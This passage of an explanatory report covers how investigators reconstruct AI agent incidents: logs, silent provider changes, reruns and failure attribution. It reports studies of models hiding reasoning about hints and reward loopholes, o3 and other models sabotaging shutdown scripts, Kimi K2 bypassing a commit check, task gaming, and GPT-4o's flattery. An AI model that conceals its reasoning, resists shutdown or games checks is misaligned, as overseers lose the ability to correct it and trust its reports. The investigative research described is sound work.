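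A log can also show what an agent did without showing what permissions it had. The deletion at the design firm shows that the agent could delete files, but not whether it could have moved them to a recoverable bin instead, or whether the firm could have limited it to one folder. Those settings are often stored in an administrator's account, and the firm may tighten them within hours of the accident. An investigator who then reruns the agent with live tools may see it fail to delete anything and wrongly conclude that the first deletion was a fluke.

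Customers usually can't keep an agent's full reasoning because they never receive it. Several providers, including OpenAI, have shown customers only a summary of what their reasoning models write before answering. Nobody can recompute what happened at each token from the summary, though it may be enough for checking an answer. Under a zero-retention contract, the full text may not survive anywhere, because the provider doesn't store it and the customer never had a readable copy.

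No log records what the user meant. Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for "a concise summary", which people can interpret differently, with one for a summary of three sentences. "Tidy up" is even vaguer. The employee may have wanted the agent to delete duplicates, or only to sort files into subfolders. Investigators have to ask the employee, who may answer differently after learning that a customer's files are gone. Rerunning the agent with a clearer request can show whether that wording would have prevented the deletion, but not what the employee meant.

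Bad intentions can be just as hard to see in a single transcript. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each conversation could look like ordinary security work. An investigator with only the second log might mistake an attack for an accident.

### How often does the reasoning omit the real cause?

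Even a complete log of an agent's reasoning may leave out what drove its decision. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and in 2025 several groups measured how often it does.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

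The same researchers also trained models on tasks with a deliberate loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six set-ups, they mentioned the loophole in less than 2% of their chains of thought. An investigator reading those transcripts would usually have found a plausible argument for the wrong answer and no mention of the loophole that led to it.

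Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) reported much lower rates in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models, without planting any hints, whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked the same question the other way round. Some models consistently gave the same answer to both versions, such as "yes", and wrote a different justification each time. This pattern appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

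The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which an outside influence had changed the answer, and Claude did not mention that influence in about three-quarters of them. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all the question pairs, most of which contained little that would lead the model to contradict itself. An incident is closer to Chen's cases, because something has already pushed the agent towards a bad action. The higher omission rate is therefore more relevant to investigators, although answering multiple-choice questions is very different from acting as an agent with access to a shared drive.

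Complicated influences are more likely to show up in a model's written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with clues that a model could use only by working through several steps. The models nearly always wrote those steps down. A plan to delete files and then hide the deletion would probably leave more evidence in the reasoning than a slight bias towards deleting anything in a folder named Old would.

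Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that openly planned, in its chain of thought, to cheat on a coding task by skipping the tests. When researchers heavily penalised models for reasoning about cheating, the models could learn to hide it. Investigators should ask the provider whether it trained the model on the content of its reasoning. If it did, a transcript with no sign of bad intent is much weaker evidence that there was none.

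All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not apply to the agents of late 2026. Investigators should still treat the chain of thought as a source of hypotheses to test. If the agent wrote that the files in Old looked like duplicates, they can give the files clearly different names and resample. If the agent deletes the folder just as often, the apparent duplication was probably not the reason. Investigators can then test the folder's name, which the agent never mentioned as a reason, by changing it and resampling.

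## What if the provider has changed the system since?

Even with a complete log, investigators can rerun an incident only if they can still run the system that was involved. After an air crash, the authorities can lock the wreckage in a hangar, but a hosted model stays on the provider's servers, where engineers keep updating it for its other users. An investigator who sends the logged input to the same address a month later may get an answer from a different system without realizing it.

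### Same name, different system

Suppose an investigator resamples the design firm's incident a month later, and the agent leaves the Old folder alone in all 100 runs. The original deletion may have been a fluke, or the provider may have changed something since.

The provider may have changed the model's weights without changing its name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, each involving further training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a provider might also quietly compress a model's weights to save money.

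A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Routing, the choice of which model or server handles a request, can change too. A provider could switch to a lighter model at busy times, or pick a variant according to the question. Chauvin and colleagues raise both possibilities but don't document a case of either. A log should still record the model that answered as well as the one the customer asked for.

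Many providers also run safety filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. If the provider responded to the deletion by adding a filter against deleting whole folders, the rerun would end in a refusal even if the model was still just as likely to attempt the deletion.

Engineers also replace the software and chips that run the model. This usually causes only small numerical differences, but a mistake can do much more damage. Eventually the provider retires the model, and the old address stops working.

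Only new or compressed weights change the model's file, so keeping a copy of the file doesn't protect against the other changes. Two sets of failures at Anthropic show how much this matters.

### Three bugs on the servers

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the way it served the models.

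According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to misconfigured servers on August 5. The problem grew much worse at the end of the month, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Another was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It caused errors in token generation that corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and of Sonnet 4 for about nine.

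The third was a previously unnoticed bug in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. The bug disrupted a fast method of finding the most probable next tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The weights did not cause the failure in any of these cases. An investigator with a perfect copy of Sonnet 4 and a complete log would have got normal answers on a healthy server, and could easily have attributed the original failure to chance. If the servers handled each request independently, a repeated request had an 84% chance of avoiding the routing bug even during the worst hour, and ten repeats would all have avoided it about 17% of the time (0.84^10 ≈ 0.17).

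Anthropic had trouble for a related reason. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Its evaluations, the standard tests it runs on its models, were evidently too coarse, because it said it would run more sensitive ones in more places. An average score can hide a fault that affects few requests. If one request in 100 reaches a bad server and half of those answers are wrong as a result, the score falls by only half a percentage point.

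InfoQ reports that Anthropic also promised better tools for debugging users' complaints "without sacrificing user privacy". This suggests that privacy controls had made it harder for its engineers to examine and reproduce the failed conversations. The engineers had the weights, the software and the servers, but they still needed detailed reports from users, which Anthropic credited with helping it identify and isolate the bugs.

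Anthropic's diagnosis also changed during the investigation. On September 9, it announced that it had found and fixed two bugs and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. The full explanation, published on September 17, listed three bugs.

For the compiler bug, Anthropic published a small program that reproduced the fault. This is better evidence than a match between the dates of a bug and of complaints. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the program only printed its results, so it would not automatically catch the bug if it came back.

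### An agent without its earlier reasoning

The next set of faults was in a scaffold. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the agent "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the complaints to three changes.

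| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning lost after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Two of these changes could have affected a session on April 1 at the same time. If the user had tried the task again on April 12, none of the three would have been in effect. The API was unaffected throughout, so a developer who sent the same task straight to the model would not have found the problem either.

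Anthropic reduced the reasoning deliberately, because Claude Code had sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed to freeze. Anthropic's tests showed that a lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable. Many users disagreed with the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change.

The reasoning was lost because of a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its own earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and became forgetful and repetitive.

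The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

Anthropic's staff were using a different version of the product from its customers, and the company has since promised that more staff will use the exact public version. An outside investigator would also be testing a different version if the scaffold had changed since the incident. The best protection is a log of what the scaffold sent to the model, because a user's screen doesn't show which reasoning the scaffold left out. With that log, an investigator could have seen, without rerunning anything, that reasoning was missing.

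After finding the bug, Anthropic had two models review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but whoever set up the test already knew there was a bug and which code a reviewer would need to see.

Anthropic had instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

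This changed rerun used a set of test tasks, not the sessions that users had complained about. It is good evidence that the instruction hurt performance in general. With many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, but that is less likely when the same drop appears in two models. The rerun can't show that the word limits spoiled any particular customer's work.

### Rolling back before finding the cause

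OpenAI had to respond to GPT-4o's flattery before it could explain the behavior. The company began releasing an update to the model on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

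People using GPT-4o therefore got at least three different systems within a few days: the new weights with the original prompt, the new weights with the edited prompt, and the old weights. During the release and the rollback, two people asking the same question at the same moment could have got answers from different versions. An investigator would need the exact time of a saved chat to identify which version produced it, and even that might not be enough.

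The rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the flattery, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had also seen the memory feature make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

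If the cause was a combination of changes, testing each one separately would not have revealed it. Tests of the finished update also missed the problem. The model did well in most of OpenAI's evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it, but none of the tests before release specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

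OpenAI was right to roll back first, just as Airbus was right to fix the A330's filter. A rollback doesn't have to destroy evidence, as long as the provider keeps a complete copy of the version it withdraws, including the prompt and the serving software. Investigators can then study the faulty version while everyone else uses the earlier one. This is an advantage over aviation, where an aircraft can't return to service while investigators are taking it apart.

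### How outsiders can detect a silent change

Customers can't inspect a hosted model, but they can send it the same request every day and watch for a shift in the answers. The answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a useful test has to distinguish a real change from this noise.

Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. For each token *i*, they averaged this value over a set of earlier requests (aᵢ) and over a set of later ones (bᵢ). They then took the average difference across all *n* tokens:

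S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

To judge whether S was larger than noise would produce, they pooled the requests, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculated S for each split. If very few random splits give an S as large as the original, the system has probably changed.

They tried this on 290 altered versions of five small models, with changes ranging from a single step of extra training to the removal of all the weights. The standard measure of accuracy is how often comparing a model with its altered version gives a higher score than comparing the model with itself, and guessing would achieve 50%.

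| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers | 67.0% | $146 |

The accuracy figure doesn't give the false alarm rate, which depends on how large a shift the tester requires before reporting a change. For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used a very high threshold of 12 standard deviations above the normal level of variation. They monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, for more than four months in total and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

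Nobody confirmed these changes. When the researchers asked four providers about some of them, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method works only where a provider reveals token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by searching for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At temperature zero, the model answers such a prompt sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so one of the answers disappears.

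When two tokens are tied, each repeat is like a coin toss. If nothing has changed, three repeats will all give the same token 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), which looks exactly like a broken tie. Ten repeats cut these false alarms to about 0.2% (2 × 0.5¹⁰). If the tie has broken, the tester will almost certainly notice, because the 50 samples collected beforehand will nearly always include both tokens.

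Chauvin and colleagues used only three repeats but averaged the results over five prompts. On altered models, this method reached about 90% accuracy by the measure used above, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. For models altered by one step of training, accuracy was 87%.

Daily checks of 53 live endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at eight. The public change log of the provider Together AI confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. An investigator who reran an incident under the old name the next day would have been testing the wrong model.

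The results of the two monitoring studies work out to about 0.9 and 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at those rates, a system would have a 19% to 45% chance of changing within three months, roughly the time a firm might take to notice a missing file. These figures are rough because some of the suspected changes may be false alarms and most of the endpoints in the larger study served models with public weights. That study detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

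All of these tests need samples from before the change, which nobody can collect after an incident. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes by comparing linguistic features of longer texts, suggests that developers share their samples through community-run observatories. This is the most useful idea in this research for incident investigation, because a public record of daily checks could help an investigator decide whether a failed rerun counts as evidence.

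The tests can't show whether a change was to the weights, the prompt or the servers, and they miss some changes. Testing the API would not have revealed the lost reasoning in Claude Code, because the fault was in the scaffold. Someone sending a few requests a day might never have reached the misconfigured Sonnet 4 servers. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't use the tied-token test on two endpoints with hidden reasoning, because they couldn't see the first token the model wrote.

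### Dated versions and change logs

Many providers offer dated model versions, which are supposed to stay the same. OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed no detectable change between June and December 2025. In the same period, Chauvin and colleagues detected three changes in deepseek-chat-v3-0324 as served by Fireworks. Fireworks may have changed only its servers, but a customer who needs to repeat a run can't tell.

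Customers should use dated versions wherever they can, because these rule out announced updates. But a dated version usually fixes only the model, so a routing mistake, a compiler bug or a new version of the scaffold can still change how the system behaves.

A change log can cover all of these if the provider knows about the change and is willing to publish it. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes hadn't described the changes in enough detail. Anthropic couldn't have listed the compiler bug before discovering it, but a list of software releases would have shown where to look.

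Providers could solve much of the problem by attaching a configuration number to every response. The number would identify the exact weights, system prompt, filters, serving software and type of chip behind that response, and the provider would keep a copy of each configuration. For a failure like the one in Claude Code, the log would also have to include the scaffold version. An investigator could then ask for the configuration that produced the failure, even if the provider had since fixed the bug.

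### Keeping retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public. The promise also covers models it uses heavily within the company after that date, and lasts at least as long as the company does. Anthropic called this a "small and low-cost first step".

Storing a model is much cheaper than keeping it available to the public. Anthropic explains that it has to retire old models because the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number. An investigation needs far less computing than public service does, since a provider could load a retired model onto a few machines for a week, rerun the incident and shut the model down again.

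Anthropic's commitment to keep model weights doesn't mention the old serving software, system prompts or filters, so the company could keep its promise and still be unable to reproduce a failure like those of August 2025. The commitment also doesn't include access to the stored weights for outside investigators. No one else has committed to keeping the weights if Anthropic goes out of business.

Anthropic has gone further for one model. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but paying users can still reach it in the Claude app and others can apply to use it through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose this model partly because users and researchers were fond of it, and did not commit to doing the same for others. Investigators need access to whichever model failed, which may well be one that nobody is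 fond of. It may not even be a public model. For example, OpenAI withdrew a research model that was involved in the breach at Hugging Face.

### The EU rule against altering evidence

The EU AI Act has a rule similar to the protection of a crash site. Under *Article 73*, before the provider of a high-risk AI system informs the authorities of a serious incident, it must not conduct any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider must report the incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay.

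The rule requires a provider to notify the authorities before changing the system, but not to get their permission. A provider that gives notice has apparently met this duty, whether or not it keeps a copy of the old version. The text also restricts investigations that alter the system and doesn't mention urgent repairs, so a company could argue that a rollback like OpenAI's is a repair and not an investigation, especially as the same paragraph requires corrective action.

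The Commission's draft guidance seems broader. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers may not alter the system during the investigation without informing the authorities if the changes could affect later analysis. This would probably cover many repairs, but it need not delay them, because sending a notice takes minutes. A better rule would also require the provider to save the complete system first, because investigators cannot rerun it from a notice alone.

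It is also unclear when the rule takes effect in practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date. The amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems changed the dates for sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so it may already apply. But the rules that define which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed sections. Until those rules apply, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system for Article 73 to cover.

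## How does rerunning a failure show its cause?

An investigator who has the complete log and can still run the system that produced it can start to test causes. Courts and engineers both rely on the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites Schneider and Breitinger, who frame the task as finding out whether an AI system caused an event and, if so, what triggered it. Both are but-for questions, the first about the whole system and the second about part of its input.

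Anyone who can rerun a language model can remove one sentence from its input and see what changes. But the model might have behaved differently on the second run even with the same input.

### One rerun proves very little

Suppose a shop's customer service agent pays a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The investigator suspects that the line "Make sure every customer leaves happy" in the system prompt caused the payment. When the investigator deletes the line and reruns the conversation, the agent refuses the refund. If the agent pays in only 18% of runs with the line in place, this refusal is weak evidence about the cause, because a single rerun would end in a refusal 82% of the time even if the line made no difference.

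Comparing rates solves this problem. The agent pays in 18 of 100 reruns of the original conversation and in 2 of 100 reruns without the sentence.

difference = 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16

standard error = √(0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.02 × 0.98/100) ≈ 0.041

95% interval = 0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.041, or about 0.08 to 0.24

The sentence raised the refund rate by about 16 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 24. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the increase, because the whole interval is well above zero. A formula that is more accurate for rates close to zero gives almost the same interval, 8 to 25. Four times as many reruns would make the interval half as wide.

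Testing many sentences raises the risk of a false positive. If the investigator tries 20 sentences that have no effect, the chance that at least one passes this test is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Any promising edit therefore needs a second set of reruns before anyone relies on it.

These rates describe the agent's tendency, not the particular refund that started the investigation, but they limit how likely that refund was to happen without the sentence. Only 2 runs in 100 end in a refund without it, so at most 2 of the 18 refunds with the sentence would have happened anyway. If the measured rates are right, at least 16 of the 18, or 89%, depended on the sentence.

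Software can now run this kind of search. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which an AI investigator picks out an odd answer, makes 5 to 15 separate edits to the prompt and resamples the answer after each. A complete case costs roughly $1 to $2. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short function returns. The programmer had named the function's two inputs "max" and "min", although they didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. After the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

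The same researchers tested whether reading a model's internal activity is a good substitute for such experiments. They asked an AI predictor whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour, and let it use one of three tools that read this activity. The predictor did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' reports usually mentioned both the suspected factor and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Tools that alter the internal activity might do better, but the researchers excluded them because using one is already a kind of experiment.

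### Failures too rare to see

If a failure's true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* reruns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* reruns without a failure. After a hundred such reruns, the failure rate could still be 3%, which would be alarming in an agent that handles thousands of customers.

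By the same rule, if one run in 1,000 fails, an investigator needs about 3,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95).

Comparing failure rates takes far more runs. To show that editing one sentence halves the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the investigator would need about 47,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At a dollar a run, that test would cost $94,000. Starting the reruns just before the failure is cheaper, because the failure is usually more common from there, but it can't test the effect of anything that happened earlier.

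Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* describes a way to make rare failures appear more often. The method compares a model before and after a round of training and exaggerates the difference. In one test, 5% of the training data was bad medical advice, and the trained model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage in about 1 run in 10,000. With the difference exaggerated, it did so in 1 run in 30. The exaggerated model isn't the one that failed, so investigators can't treat its failure rate as the original's, but it can produce examples of a failure they might otherwise never see.

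### Keeping the random draws fixed

Suppose that deleting the sentence had cut refunds only from 18% to 12%. Those rates alone wouldn't show how many of the original refunds depended on the sentence. At one extreme, 12 of the 18 original refunds per 100 runs would have happened anyway. At the other, none of them would have, and the 12 refunds without the sentence would all come from runs that had originally ended in a refusal. To find out, the investigator has to work out how each run would have ended without the sentence but with the same random draws.

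The software picks each token by adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the model's scores, a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. The investigator can therefore edit the input, which changes the scores, and reuse the recorded random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "counterfactual" only for this kind of rerun, and calls it an "intervention" when the input is edited and new numbers are drawn.

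*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with two tokens. The model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, and the software picks A. If an edit raises A to 70% and the software reuses the same random numbers, it must pick A again, because A's total has risen relative to B's. With fresh numbers, it would pick B 30% of the time, and an investigator might wrongly attribute the change to the edit. If the edit instead lowers A to 50%, the software still picks A with the old numbers in five cases out of six (0.5/0.6). In the sixth, the edit causes it to pick B.

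For cases where the provider didn't log the seed, Ravfogel and colleagues developed an algorithm that works backwards from a text to random numbers that could have produced it. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so the investigator gets a range of possible outcomes, though a narrower one than new random numbers would give. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered numbers to rewrite student work for a different target score while keeping it close to the original.

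The method works best on short texts. Once an edited run produces one extra word, every later random number applies to a different position in the text, and reusing the same numbers soon means very little. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves fixed draws for future work partly for this reason. The answer also depends on the sampling code. Another procedure could give A and B the same probabilities but switch between them in different cases, so the investigator has to know which procedure the provider used.

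### Which instructions set off Grok?

In July 2025 xAI explained a public failure by rerunning it with changes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company had updated code that fed Grok's replies on X, and outdated instructions got back into the model's input. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

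xAI's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, describes "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. xAI identified three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

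This account is plausible and explains why the worst replies tended to follow ugly threads. But the statement doesn't include failure rates or the number of runs, or show whether any one line alone was enough to produce the posts or all three were needed.

Others suspected different causes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a line xAI added to its published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek thought Grok's training had probably played a part too. Elon Musk, xAI's owner, wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes the post.

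These explanations can all be right. Without the three lines, the model might never have praised Hitler, and a differently trained model might have followed the same lines harmlessly. xAI could have tested the second possibility by giving the lines to an older version of Grok. Which cause matters more depends on what the company wants to fix. Deleting three lines is quick, but if the training is at fault, some other line could set off the same behaviour later.

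### Was it trying to survive?

Another case from 2025 shows how far researchers can narrow an explanation by repeatedly rerunning a test with changes. The research group Palisade gave models some maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown script to finish the problems. Many readers saw this as a sign of a survival instinct.

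*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports a reanalysis by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. The team counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away, so a model that stopped to save its work counted as resisting.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
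|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| User says to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| User says allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team concluded that the model was unsure which of two instructions took priority. Its chain of thought supports this: in 89% of the runs where it had been told to allow a shutdown and still didn't, the reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the clearer wording, o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 runs each. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of resistance could still be as high as 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for each OpenAI model.

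But ambiguity can't explain every model's behaviour. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that Palisade's own clearer wordings reduced resistance without ending it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tested Palisade's wordings and found them less effective than theirs. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs (interval 96% to 98%), despite an explicit instruction not to. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%.

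Readers also disagreed about what the Gemini results meant. One objected that the model may well have worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, and gave way when the user's instruction was firm enough. Both explanations predict every row of the table, so the reruns show what turns the behaviour on and off, but not whether it is better described as confusion or as a weak drive to finish the task. They count heavily against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, at least in Gemini, because the threat of being wiped made no measurable difference.

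### From trigger to motive

Whether an agent acted from confusion or intent affects which fix will work. If it deleted the code that monitors it because it mistook the code for clutter, a confirmation prompt will probably prevent a repeat, but an agent that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the prompt. *Model Forensics*, a 2026 paper by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, is about telling such cases apart. According to *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), it proposes a motive for each of six cases and tests it with edits designed for that case.

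One of the six involves Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with public weights. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit, or save, its work. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work it would take to fix the errors.

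The model's shortcuts looked like laziness. If so, it should take fewer of them when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall steadily as the researchers removed errors. If the model had instead misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when the researchers asked it about the same situation in the third person, but it never did.

The researchers then looked for signs of concealment by letting the model choose how closely someone would review its work. The model didn't choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut. They treat this result cautiously, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested or misunderstood the choice.

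A steady response like this is better evidence than a single deletion, because few other explanations predict it. *Why do models task game* applies similar reasoning to models that satisfy a test without really doing the task. DeepSeek v4 Pro did this more or less often depending on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success, a pattern that a crude habit wouldn't produce.

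### Which step made the agent fail?

Developers often want a narrower answer, such as the step at which a long run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 cases from 127 systems of cooperating agents. It defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, the earliest counts as the cause.

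Language models did badly at finding the cause of a failure by reading the logs. The best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases and the step responsible in 14.2%. People found the work hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labeling the failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

Scores have risen since then. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) trained a system on a language model's internal activity while the model reads a log. The system's first guess at the faulty step was right more often than any rival's on Who&When and three newer benchmarks. Its accuracy was 5.65 percentage points higher than the best rival's on Who&When's automatically designed systems and 9.19 points higher on the hand-built one.

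Higher scores show closer agreement with the labels, but the Who&When labels are experts' opinions about how a but-for test would turn out, and nobody ran the test. A successor, Who&When Pro, uses planted errors instead. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, its makers replay the start of a run exactly and then inject one mistake, which gives them 12,326 labels of known origin. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, though. Canale and Soulis's benchmark doesn't need such labels because it carries out each proposed fix, but few others work that way. Among 41 papers on agent failures, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found between one and three that restored a working state partway through a run and continued with the same agent.

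Even with real reruns, the step identified as the cause depends on the rule used to choose it. *Causal Agent Replay* notes that resampling an early, harmless step also redraws every later one, so the harmless step can seem to matter. It therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome. Who&When picks the earliest step whose correction would have helped. For the agent that deleted the Old folder, Who&When's rule might pick the step where the agent listed the folder without opening anything, while *Causal Agent Replay*'s rule might pick the step where it wrote that the files were duplicates. Both steps contributed to the deletion, and a developer could reasonably fix either.

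### Two causes at once

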